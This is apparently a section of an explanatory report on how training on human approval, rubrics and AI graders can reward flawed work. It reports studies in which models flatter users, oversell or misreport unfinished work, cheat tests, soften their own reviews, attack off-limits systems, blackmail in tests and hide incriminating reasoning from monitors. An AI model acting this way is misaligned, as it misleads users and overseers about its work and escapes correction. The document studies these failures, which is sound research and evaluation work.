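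*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives OpenAI's explanation for why an update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. The update included several changes, one of which was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed, in an early assessment, that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Because the changes were made at once, the episode doesn't show what thumbs-up data alone does to a model.

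This case is better evidence of how a company can miss the problem. The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, but none of them specifically tracked sycophancy. A small group of users tried it before the launch and seemed to like it. The only warning came from some expert testers, who said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off but had no measurement to support this. OpenAI decided to trust the users, which it later described as the wrong call. Much as in the worked example, approval had gone up while the answers got worse.

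OpenAI has since promised to block launches over problems of this kind even when the measurements look good. It also planned to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, according to its first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. That should help when people eventually discover that they received bad advice, but it won't help when they never find out.

OpenAI corrected the mistake quickly because, once enough people had used the model, it was easy to recognise without special knowledge that it was praising terrible ideas. A model that had learned to overstate the strength of its evidence in a technical report might have continued for much longer, since most readers would have had no reason to complain.

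### Can developers subtract the bias?

Developers who know how evaluators go wrong could correct the approval scores before training on them. In the worked example, subtracting the exact bias from every score would raise accuracy at *β* = 0.1 from 38% to 97%. If the developers had measured the effect of polish only on correct answers, they would subtract 0.2 from the score of every polished answer, and accuracy would rise only to 68%. Polished mistakes would still have the highest score, so accuracy would still decline, though starting at a lower *β* than without the correction, and would be 45% at *β* = 0.05.

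Shapira and colleagues work out a correction for sycophancy that subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement, and cite a 2024 experiment by Henry Papadatos and Rachel Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy. The correction requires a reliable way to detect agreement, which is difficult when an answer endorses a belief only through which points it includes. A model trained with the penalty may also learn to give agreeable answers that the detector misses.

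It also requires questions on which someone knows that the user is wrong. Such questions are easy to find in trivia. In the worked example, a penalty of 0.09 on every wrong answer would keep accuracy at 60% when *β* is 0.1, but a developer who could recognise every wrong answer wouldn't need the evaluators.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make a more ambitious proposal to model what the evaluator believes she is seeing. They use a well-known experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand learning to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only between the camera and the ball but looked as if it was holding the ball, and people approved. If developers know that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, they can credit her approval to grasping instead of to what the hand really did.

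In mathematical terms, Lang and Forré assume that the evaluator cares about certain features of the robot's behaviour and attaches a value *vₖ* to each feature *k*. Let *fₖ* be the extent to which a feature is really present, and *f̂ₖ* the extent to which she believes it is present. The behaviour's true worth to her, and the score she gives it, are then

$$\text{worth}=\sum_k f_k v_k \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{score}=\sum_k \hat f_k v_k$$

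Developers who know her beliefs can work backwards from the scores to the values, and then use the values to calculate the true worth of any behaviour. Suppose she gives 10 to a video in which she believes the hand grasped the ball and lifted it. The developers know only that the two features are worth 10 together. If she gives 4 to another video in which she believes the hand grasped the ball without lifting it, grasping must be worth 4 and lifting 6. If every video seemed to her to show both or neither, the developers couldn't separate the two values. That would matter only if the hand could do one without the other, because they wouldn't know how to reward a grasp without a lift. Lang and Forré call a model of her beliefs complete when there is no ambiguity left about how to reward any possible behaviour.

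The method assumes that the developers know which features the evaluator cares about, what she believes about each output and which features each output really has. *When Your AIs Deceive You*, an earlier paper by Lang and others, described a belief as a set of probabilities for everything that might have happened. Lang and Forré consider that unrealistic, so they switched to features, but they admit that nobody has a full list of those either.

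People may not always have a settled judgement for a model to learn. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up an answer on the spot when asked for a preference, and that this is common for the value judgements that matter most in alignment. In two sets of training data, they found that evaluators' inconsistencies leaned in a particular direction and so would not average out. When they removed the most inconsistent evaluators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of the prompts. This doesn't show which verdicts were better, but it does mean that seemingly neutral data cleaning may change what the model learns.

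On many fuzzy tasks, even a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs would not solve the hardest part, which is telling whether the work has the features she values. In the robot example, a second camera can show whether the hand is holding the ball. But a research report's quality depends partly on whether its conclusion is correct, and modelling the evaluator might only confirm that she values correct conclusions, without revealing which reports have them.

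Lang and Forré suggest that the developers might get round this by using a substitute for the true model of her beliefs, as long as it is complete and flexible enough to represent everything the true one could. They propose building it from a large AI model, in the hope that that model's internal workings already represent the features people care about, perhaps including ones people can't judge for themselves. The proposal is preliminary, and they haven't tried it.

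The evidence on whether models keep such knowledge in a usable form is mixed. The shop assistant in Liang and colleagues' experiment still seemed to have accurate information about the facts it misreported, which is encouraging. Wen and colleagues tried to detect wrong programs from their model's internal activity. The method they used had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on theirs. One possible reason is that their model had no information about which of its programs were wrong, which would have left the method nothing to detect.

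## What do current models do when nobody can easily check?

A model trained on flawed approval could learn to make its work look better than it is. In April 2026 the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt reported similar behavior from leading models when he gave them hard tasks. His account, Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, mainly concerns Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He says they oversold their work, kept quiet about problems, stopped early while claiming to have finished, and often cheated on very hard tasks, though he doesn't think they were pursuing a secret plan.

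### One user's experience

Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code, which can do other work while it waits for a slow step. The model wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because the code they ran hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had made the conversion, it said it hadn't.

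Several of his other examples follow the same pattern. One model ran a script to set up new computers, got error messages showing that it had failed, and told him the job was done. Another model built a set of multi-step questions that gave away the result of one of the steps. It showed him a tidy sample without comment when he asked to see some of the data, but named the flaw at once when he asked whether there were any issues.

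He also had several copies of a model try to raise a score by different methods, then asked another model to combine the methods and describe how they differed. One method had achieved its high score by blatantly cheating. A careful reader could work this out from the summary, but it didn't flag the cheating, and he wasted time tuning a combination that included that method. On some kinds of very hard task with no clean automatic score, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time.

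Telling the models to be thorough helped less than one might expect. Greenblatt gave Opus 4.5 a checklist to complete before stopping, and it skipped steps or claimed it was short of time when there was no time limit. He then set up the software so that the model could stop only after printing a statement that it had completed the whole checklist, but it sometimes printed the statement without having finished the checklist.

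A second copy of the model, acting as a reviewer, caught many of these problems, but the first copy's write-ups often misled it, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told it exactly what kind of cheating to look for. When the working model launched the reviewer itself, it sometimes gave instructions that led to a softer review. Reviewers' ratings could also be surprisingly weakly related to real progress, partly because the attempts that cheated achieved less but looked better. Greenblatt estimates that prompts and reviews tailored to each problem solved about 80% of one problem and 50% of a related one, but he had to know what the problems were before he could tailor anything to them.

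He is harshest about conceptual and writing tasks, where running a program doesn't help to assess the result. The models seemed to him to be barely trying on these tasks. This part of his account is the most relevant to hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, but it has the least support because he describes no specific case.

All of this is one expert's experience. He often left models working alone for long periods on projects near the limit of their abilities, and he expects people who work closely with a model on ordinary programming to see less of this behaviour. He also considered other people's impressions, and some told him that OpenAI's coding tool Codex oversold its work less. He didn't count failures systematically, and he admits he is guessing about why the models behave this way. But his best examples, such as the model reporting success after the set-up script failed, don't depend on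 those guesses.

### Tasks with no honest solution

Developers have measured something similar by giving models programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. A model can admit that it failed, falsely claim success, or cheat, for instance by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. The experimenters know in advance that any claim of success is false, so they don't need to judge the quality of the work.

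Anthropic counted how often its models tried to cheat the tests on such tasks, then repeated the experiment with an added instruction not to. Bowkis and colleagues cite the 45% result for Claude Opus 4.7 as a sign that this sort of behaviour gets worse as tasks get harder. The results for five models were:

| Claude model | Cheating by default | Cheating when told not to | Relative fall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
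| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | 72% |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 47% |
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% | 44% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% | 31% |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 17% |

Every cheating rate is a multiple of 2.5%, as it would be if each came from 40 attempts. If so, the differences between the default rates mean little, because 18 cheats in 40 attempts (45%) is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 31% to 60%. But the fall from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is too large to be chance.

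Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave OpenAI's models an impossible programming task and looked at what they reported. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. In Apollo's other tests of covert behaviour, GPT-5.5 did nothing deceptive.

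The 45% and the 29% measure different behaviors, since a model can cheat a test and say so, or leave the test alone and lie about the result. They therefore don't show that Opus 4.7 is less honest than GPT-5.5. The figures also don't show how often either behavior happens in ordinary use, where most tasks have a solution. But GPT-5.5 was the newest of the three OpenAI models and did worst, so false reports don't automatically become rarer as models become more capable.

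### Is the behaviour becoming less common?

Leike's evidence from 2025 is encouraging. Early that year, he was nervous enough about the models coming out of heavy reinforcement learning to write an internal memo at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was prone to rigging test cases, and OpenAI's o3 lied a lot. But he reports in *Alignment is not solved* that later models did not bear out his worries. In Anthropic's automated audits, Sonnet 4.5 (September) behaved much better than the models released in May, and Opus 4.5 (November) did better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5. Harmful acts by models working on their own, such as blackmailing people to avoid replacement, fell to essentially zero in Anthropic's tests from Sonnet 4.5 onwards.

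Some of this improvement might only reflect newer models getting better at recognising the audits. Leike's team found and removed a set of training data that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to suspect a test. The finished model suspected tests much less and also misbehaved much less, whereas one would expect it to misbehave more if suspicion explained the good scores.

Yet Opus 4.5, the best Claude model by Leike's measure, is one of the two that Greenblatt complains about. Both men can be right, because the audits cover misconduct that a judge can recognise by reading a transcript, such as blackmail. Recognising that a research report has left out the hardest third of the assignment without saying so takes knowledge of the assignment and often an inspection of the code. Greenblatt gives further reasons for the mismatch: his use of the models is unusual, Anthropic may have improved its own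 measures more than the underlying behaviour, and it has a commercial reason to understate problems. He also argues that a fixed set of tests can mislead over time. If models misbehave most near the limit of their ability, the old tests get easier for them as they become more capable, and their scores improve even though they behave as before on the new hardest tasks.

The improvement wasn't steady in 2026. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 continue internal coding sessions from the same points and used an AI monitor to look for misconduct. It estimated that GPT-5.5 was slightly worse than GPT-5.4 in several categories, though nearly all the misconduct was minor. For example, GPT-5.5 more often acted as though existing work were its own and ignored limits on which changes it could make. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5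 to go beyond what the user intended.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, reversed this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test built from coding tasks chosen to tempt a model into dishonesty, such as reporting checks that it never ran. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship, gave misleading final reports four times as often as Astra. In a simpler test, the task needed a web search but the search tool was broken, and Sol failed to mention this ten times as often. These are not the same tasks that Apollo gave GPT-5.5, so they don't reveal whether Astra's rate of false reports is above or below 29%. Some of the other results are:

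| Behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tried to get round a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits system while attempting a nearly impossible task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | 36% | 0.17% |
| Received a flag for minor misconduct on an internal coding task | 19.46% | 13.62% |

The last row is the closest to everyday work because it comes from 54,218 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding tool. Minor misconduct includes overstating confidence and claiming too much success. The monitor still flagged about one Astra task in seven, and the improvement is much smaller than in the other rows, which come from tests that OpenAI or Apollo designed to provoke misbehaviour.

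OpenAI's monitor relied on the reasoning that the models write out before they act, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the fall in flags could therefore reflect misconduct that the monitor can no longer detect. Astra also showed more awareness of being tested, which it mentioned in 50.6% of Apollo's samples at its highest reasoning setting. Apollo, which ran the data-labelling experiment in the third row, considers the low rates of misbehaviour weak evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. This seems too pessimistic about the broken search tool, since a model that admits the tool is broken has done the right thing whether or not it suspects a test. Apollo's caution seems more reasonable when a model has refrained from something it might do unobserved.

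Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports no new concerning alignment properties. It compares the model with Claude Fable 5, whose alignment risk Anthropic had already judged very low. A developer can honestly reach such a verdict about a model that still exaggerates how much of a job it has finished, because these risk assessments are mainly about serious harm, and exaggerating progress on a coding project is much less serious.

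### Work that passes the tests

Models can also fall short without saying anything false when their work is checked only narrowly. In 2025 METR gave an AI agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real tasks from large open-source projects. The agent's code passed the automated tests written by the projects' programmers in 38% of cases. METR then had people review the code as if deciding whether to add it to the project, and none of the code they reviewed was ready to use. It typically lacked adequate tests of its own, documentation or proper formatting. Even the code that passed would have needed another 20 to 30 minutes of work, about a third of the time an experienced programmer would have needed for the whole task.

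So the agent had often done most of the job, and its users would still have saved time if they noticed what was missing. The model is also old now. But the comparison shows that a score can be accurate about what it measures and still give the wrong impression of whether the work is finished, because the tests weren't written to find the remaining faults.

Benchmarks seldom include work that needs a person to find such faults. Somebody has to grade every task again for each new model, and a task that takes an expert an afternoon to grade soon becomes too expensive. So designers tend to choose tasks with automatic checks, and the benchmark contains less fuzzy work than the job it is supposed to represent.

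Suppose half of a programmer's work is easy to grade, and a model succeeds at 80% of that half but only 30% of the other. Its success rate across all the work is 55%, but it would score 77.5% on a benchmark where 95% of the tasks are easy to grade. If a new model succeeded at 95% of the easy-to-grade work and still 30% of the rest, the benchmark score would rise by about 14 points and the success rate across all the work by 7.5.

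The gap may widen over time if Wei's "verifier's law" holds. Automatic checks also help a model during a task, because it can run them, find failures and try again. A high score on long tasks with such checks is evidence of skill, but it is weak evidence about tasks that give the model no feedback on its progress.

One way to include more fuzzy work is to collect tasks that engineers have just finished. The engineer saves a copy of the project and a note of the goal before starting, and an AI agent later attempts the same task from the same point. Because the problem is still fresh in mind, the engineer can judge the agent's attempt far more quickly than a stranger could. This won't help much with tasks like writing a strategy document, where the engineer may be no surer of the right answer after finishing.

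### Inability, incentives or unclear instructions?

Some of these failures probably come from a lack of ability. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 look for security flaws in widely used software, the model could keep an investigation going for days, but it was poor at deciding which leads deserved more effort. Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete less often than Opus 4.5, and Greenblatt attributes most of the improvement to the newer model's ability to hold a million tokens of text at once, five times as many as the older one. This lets it get further into a task before problems start.

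But inability doesn't explain the broken search tool, because a model needs little skill to notice that a search has failed and say so. It also doesn't explain why models tend to overstate rather than understate how well they did. A worker who couldn't tell good work from bad would sometimes apologise for work that was fine, but Greenblatt almost never saw a model volunteer that it might have done badly. When the models did admit failure, they tended to blame something outside their control or declare a difficult task impossible.

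He thinks the main cause is how developers grade hard-to-check work during training. Suppose a grader notices a missing section 30% of the time, but the section is so difficult that an attempt would visibly fail 50% of the time. If the grader takes off one point in either case, a model loses 0.3 points on average by leaving the section out and 0.5 by attempting it. A model trained on those scores will learn to leave it out, and not to report the omission if reporting it would lose the point for certain.

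This fits Greenblatt's observation that the models tended to skip difficult parts where an omission was hard to spot, and to run narrow tests that were sure to pass rather than the whole program. It also fits the experiment by Wen and colleagues in which a model rewarded for passing easy tests learned to write programs that passed little else. But Greenblatt can't see how Anthropic trains its models. The decisive experiment would be to train two copies of a model on the same hard-to-check tasks, grade one more strictly than the other, and compare how honestly they report unfinished work.

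Greenblatt also treats a model's immediate admission that it hadn't finished as a sign that it may have known all along. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because he mentions that models sometimes take a request to look for issues as a hint that there is one. A model once kept asking him where the problem was when there wasn't any. To test this fairly, a researcher would also ask the same question after completed jobs and count how often the model wrongly says it didn't finish.

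Unclear instructions explain some of the cheating. The added instruction cut Opus 4.7's rate by almost three quarters. In tests described by OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute found an even larger effect when it gave Astra difficult security challenges in a simulated environment. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet access more explicitly. The first version of the task was arguably ambiguous, but few people would take that as permission to plant malicious code in somebody else's project.

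Clearer instructions are worth giving, but they work best against misconduct the user has anticipated. Greenblatt explicitly told Opus 4.5 to finish the job and not to stop early, but it often did. For fuzzy tasks, it may also be impossible to define what counts as finished. "Consider the strongest objections" is a clear instruction, but a model can appear to follow it by answering three weak ones, and a reader who doesn't know the strong ones won't notice.

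The incentive explanation seems the most important of the three because it accounts for both the existence and the direction of the errors. If it is right, the behaviour should improve first where developers can tell an honest report from a dishonest one. The Astra results so far appear to fit that prediction.

In April 2026 Greenblatt put the probability at about 70% that within a year the problems he described would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to using the models, and at about 45% that they would be almost completely gone. Both forecasts apply to tasks as demanding for the models of 2027 as his were for Opus 4.6, and he was more confident of improvement on early stopping than on overselling. He thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts often disagree and running a program doesn't show who is right. This last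 forecast will be much harder to score, because somebody would first have to establish how good the work was.

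## Can rubrics and AI graders supply the missing criteria?

If models leave out the hard part of a job because whoever grades them during training doesn't notice, developers could tell the grader what to look for. A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an answer, and developers can write a separate one for every question. A doctor can often name ten things that the answer to one patient should contain, even though nobody can state in general what makes medical advice good. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of such methods, claims that breaking quality into parts makes it feasible to verify, even on tasks with no checkable answer.

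### From a checklist to a reward

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train small language models on about 20,000 medical questions and a similar number of scientific ones. For each medical question, GPT-4o read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, labelling each one essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. The model in training then wrote 16 answers, and an AI grader, GPT-4o-mini, judged which criteria each answer met. If *cⱼ* is 1 when an answer meets criterion *j* and 0 when it doesn't, and *wⱼ* is the criterion's weight, the answer's reward is

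$$r=\frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Training then uses this reward in place of a reward model's score.

Suppose the parent of a healthy three-year-old who weighs 14 kilograms asks how to treat a fever. The rubric below is invented, but it uses the weights that Gunjal and colleagues gave their four labels.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Lists warning signs that call for urgent care | 1.0 | Met | Met |
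| Gives a paracetamol dose for the child's weight | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Advises giving plenty to drink | 0.7 | Not met | Met |
| Explains that a fever is usually harmless | 0.3 | Not met | Met |
| Avoids recommending aspirin | 0.9 | Met | Met |
| **Reward** | | **0.74** | **1.00** |

Answer A recommends 210 milligrams of paracetamol, a normal dose for that weight. Answer B recommends 2,100 milligrams, which could damage the child's liver. A grader that only checks whether the answer gives a dose for the child's weight will credit both, and B will get the higher reward because it also mentions drinks and explains what a fever is. Training on this rubric would push the model towards answers like B.

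A doctor who foresaw this mistake could write a rubric that requires a dose of about 210 milligrams. But the next answer might contain the right dose along with advice that the parent repeat it every hour.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single mark out of ten. This worked better overall than the weighted sum, perhaps because a grader giving an overall mark can penalize a dangerous dose that the rubric doesn't mention. But developers can no longer see exactly what earned the mark.

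### Do experts and AI graders agree?

Developers also use rubrics to test finished models. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians from 60 countries helped develop it, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) count 48,562 rubric criteria in HealthBench, or nearly ten per conversation.

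OpenAI compared its AI grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians who judged whether answers met certain criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, report that the grader agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another, with both figures ranging from 55% to 75%. They also found that the physicians judging a case, usually two, disagreed in 22.5% of 29,511 cases. The physicians marked criteria as met 77% of the time, and two people marking at random at that rate would disagree in about 35% of cases. The physicians' disagreement was therefore only about a third lower than expected by chance, as it was for the NeurIPS committees.

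Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts depended on the particular case. Differences between physicians, such as how strict they were, explained 2.4% of it, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Borgohain and Mariathas estimate that these information gaps explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so better-written test cases would help, but not much.

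*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), another OpenAI benchmark, covers office work. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, each based on something a professional had produced. The tasks take an expert seven hours on average. For 220 of them, other professionals compared unlabeled work from models and a human expert. They judged each piece of work as a whole instead of ticking off criteria, and a comparison took them over an hour on average.

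Because this is so expensive, the researchers also trained an AI grader to imitate the experts' verdicts. Two experts agreed 70.8% of the time, and the grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time. Picking a winner at random would give about 50% agreement, so the grader beat chance by only about three quarters as much as a second expert did. Agreement was highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to tell from a human's, so graders may become less dependable as models improve.

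Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the 2025 models tested, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with human experts. It was particularly strong on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was particularly strong on accuracy. Perhaps good layout deserved to win, but the same result would appear if graders approved attractive work more readily than correct work. An AI grader trained on their verdicts would learn any such preference.

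### Does training on rubrics help?

Gunjal and colleagues compared rubrics with simpler rewards by training models on HealthBench questions and testing them on others:

| What the grader had during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---:|
| Only the question and the answer | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |
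| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Splitting a question into parts seems to help in itself, since even the rubric written without a reference answer raised the score by eight points. Copying the criteria from a good answer added another four, but that isn't possible for a question nobody has answered yet.

These scores should be read with some caution because HealthBench also grades with rubrics, and in the main experiments the researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the grader in both training and testing. A model could have gained by learning what GPT-4o-mini tends to accept. That is less likely to explain the improvement on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions with known answers. There, training on rubrics beat training on the grader's unaided ratings by up to 7% in relative terms.

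*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) applies the method to research plans. Experts preferred the trained model's plans to the original model's in 70% of their verdicts. They also judged that the trained model's plans met more of the criteria (79.8% against 73.8%), though they tended to count a criterion as met if a plan addressed it at all. This is good evidence that the plans looked better to experts, but the AI-written ideas that Si and colleagues tested also looked better until people carried them out.

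### Gaming the grader and gaming the rubric

Reward hacking is when a model raises its score without doing the intended task any better. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens with rubrics. They trained copies of a small model with either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, then regraded the answers with a panel of three leading models from different companies. At regular intervals, they took the criteria that the training grader had just started to credit and calculated what share all three panel models rejected.

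With the weak grader, that share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. By the end, most of the new credit was for things that all three panel members said the answers hadn't done. With the stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't rise. The medical model trained with the weak grader reached its best HealthBench score partway through training and later lost a quarter of its gain, while the one trained with the stronger grader kept improving. Gunjal and colleagues had used the same weak grader on a similar model, so their HealthBench results may include some hacking.

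The weaker grader's mistakes were mundane. It gave credit when an answer covered only one part of a two-part criterion, implied a required claim without stating it, or was on the right topic but didn't make the required point. The stronger grader made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often.

But a better grader can't make up for a gap in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the stronger grader to answers from the same model before training. The panel of three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubrics, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, they thought training had improved completeness by 1.07 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

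The likely reason is that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded an answer for including something, while only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. It is fairly easy to list the facts an answer should contain but very hard to list all the ways it could mislead. The trained model wrote longer answers with more claims, and more of those claims were false.

The judges that worked without rubrics were still AI models, and no doctor decided which verdict was right. Much of the decline was in conciseness, which some patients may not mind, but factual correctness also fell, and that is harder to excuse. The researchers ran each experiment only once, mostly on a model far smaller than today's best, so the exact numbers may not hold in repeat runs or for larger models.

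### Errors that aren't on the list

*When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what medical rubrics overlook by planting a single error in an otherwise unchanged answer and scoring both versions. In one example, a dose a hundred times too high made no noticeable difference to the score. Clinicians reviewed a sample of 117 pairs and, in about 80% of their reviews, judged that the error could change the diagnosis or treatment.

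The most common result was a tie. With ties counted as half a win, HealthBench's rubrics favoured the original answer 60% of the time, and the rubrics of a newer version for professionals did little better than the 50% expected by chance. One slip in a long answer should perhaps lower the score by only a few points, but it often didn't lower the score at all. Clinicians agreed unanimously that some kinds of error, such as wrong doses, could matter, yet the rubrics were among the least likely to catch them.

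Adding a criterion for each known type of error helped the grader catch 91% of the fabricated evidence, but the grader also often flagged real studies as fabricated, especially ones published after its training data ended. Searching for evidence on every claim exposed the planted error in about 78% of a set of pairs that the rubrics had scored equally. It also raised doubts about 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified those answers, so some of the doubts may have been justified.

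Experts can also leave something off a list because they can't put it into words. If the neonatal nurses had written a rubric before researchers interviewed them, it would have lacked the cues they relied on.

### Graders that make the same mistakes

Pombal and colleagues used criteria that a program can check, such as whether code passes a particular test, to measure whether AI graders favour their own work. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failed code as failed code from unrelated models. The ratio is so high partly because GPT-5 rarely made mistakes about other models' code. It also doesn't necessarily reflect favouritism, since a model that misses a bug while writing a program may well miss it again while grading.

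On HealthBench, this bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points, though four of the twelve graders were clearly less lenient with their own answers than with those of unrelated models. On another test, a majority vote of five graders reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Criteria that describe a fault were more vulnerable to the bias than criteria that describe a merit. Adding more criteria about faults to correct the imbalance that Mahmoud and colleagues found could therefore increase the bias.

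Hiding which model wrote an answer does little to stop AI graders from favoring their own. In the medical experiments of *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every grader ranked its own answer higher than other graders ranked it, with or without a rubric. Telling the graders which model had written each answer slightly reduced the effect.

Using another company's model as the grader looks like a better solution, but two companies' models can still have the same blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. A simplified version of their measure starts with the share of questions that two models both get right or both get wrong, then corrects it for chance:

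$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed share}-\text{share expected by chance}}{1-\text{share expected by chance}}$$

If two models are each right on 80% of questions and their errors are independent, they will both be right on 64% and both be wrong on 4%, so they will match on 68%. If they instead match on 90%, *κ* is 0.69 and they are both wrong on 15%. Suppose one model grades the other by comparing their answers, and the two tend to give the same wrong answers. The grader could then miss 15 of every 20 mistakes, compared with at most 4 if their errors were independent.

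Goel and colleagues had nine AI graders judge models' answers to questions with known solutions, without showing them the solutions. One grader, Qwen2.5-72B, judged its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67% of the time. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was actually right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

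They also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their data is from early 2025 or before, so it doesn't show whether this is still true. If it is, panels of leading models, including the one Mahmoud and colleagues used, are less independent than they look.

A specific rubric can reduce the problem. Farrow and colleagues found that strong and weak graders gave more similar results when the criteria included specific facts, since the graders had to supply less knowledge themselves. But whoever writes the rubric has to get those facts right. If a model writes it, its mistakes can become the standard for other models.

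### Refining the rubric

Leike responds to such worries in *Alignment is not solved* by arguing that developers don't need a perfect rubric at the start. They could probably write one carefully, train a model to score well on it, see how the model cheats, and refine the rubric until it is so hard to hack that AI researchers produce something interesting.

Others have started to automate parts of this. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes a way to repair a rubric's defects before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes hiding a random subset of the criteria at each training step so that the model can't tailor its answers to a fixed list. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately give a grader known biases so that they can see when a model starts to exploit those biases.

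Refining a rubric depends on someone recognising that a high-scoring answer is bad. Wang and colleagues can recognise such answers because they planted the bias themselves. *Rubric Dropout* uses a stronger grader to show that the training grader is too generous, but developers of the most capable models have no stronger grader. They have to rely on a person to read the high-scoring answers, notice that something is wrong, work out what it is and add a criterion.

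A reader who knows paracetamol doses would soon fix the rubric for the feverish child, but one who doesn't would still approve Answer B after ten more rounds. The process stops when the reader can find nothing more to object to, which happens when the answers are good but also when the reader can't see their remaining faults. As in training on human approval, the bad answers that survive become harder to recognise. AI critics might help the reader to see more, although a misleading write-up can fool the critics too.

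Leike expects that people can understand what an AI that does research at a human level is doing, because alignment research is their own field. This is reasonable for code and many experiments, but the reviewers in the *BMJ* trial were also working in their own field and missed most of the planted errors. Leike accepts that the problem gets worse once models do things people no longer understand. He compares it to improving a score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

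He also argues that the rubric only has to produce promising results, because models could then repeat the most interesting ones many times to see whether they hold up. For experiments, this would catch a lot of mistakes that a rubric misses, but not a wrong interpretation of a result that comes out the same every time. A commenter on Leike's post adds that it would be impractical to double-check every fuzzy decision in a research project.

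### Which tasks become tractable?

Rubrics work best when experts can say in advance most of what a good answer contains, and when a grader can check each item without much judgement. Gunjal and colleagues recommend writing criteria that a grader can apply without specialist knowledge. This is often possible for routine medical advice, or for a note handing a patient over to another doctor. Developers would still need to check the facts separately and penalise padding to some degree. With both safeguards, rubrics seem clearly better than asking a grader for its general impression.

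Rubrics can supply some of the criteria for judging research plans. A rubric can require a control group, a large enough sample and a realistic budget, and a model that learns to include them has learned something useful. But a rubric can't establish whether the question is worth asking, and a plan that meets every criterion may still fail for a reason nobody thought of.

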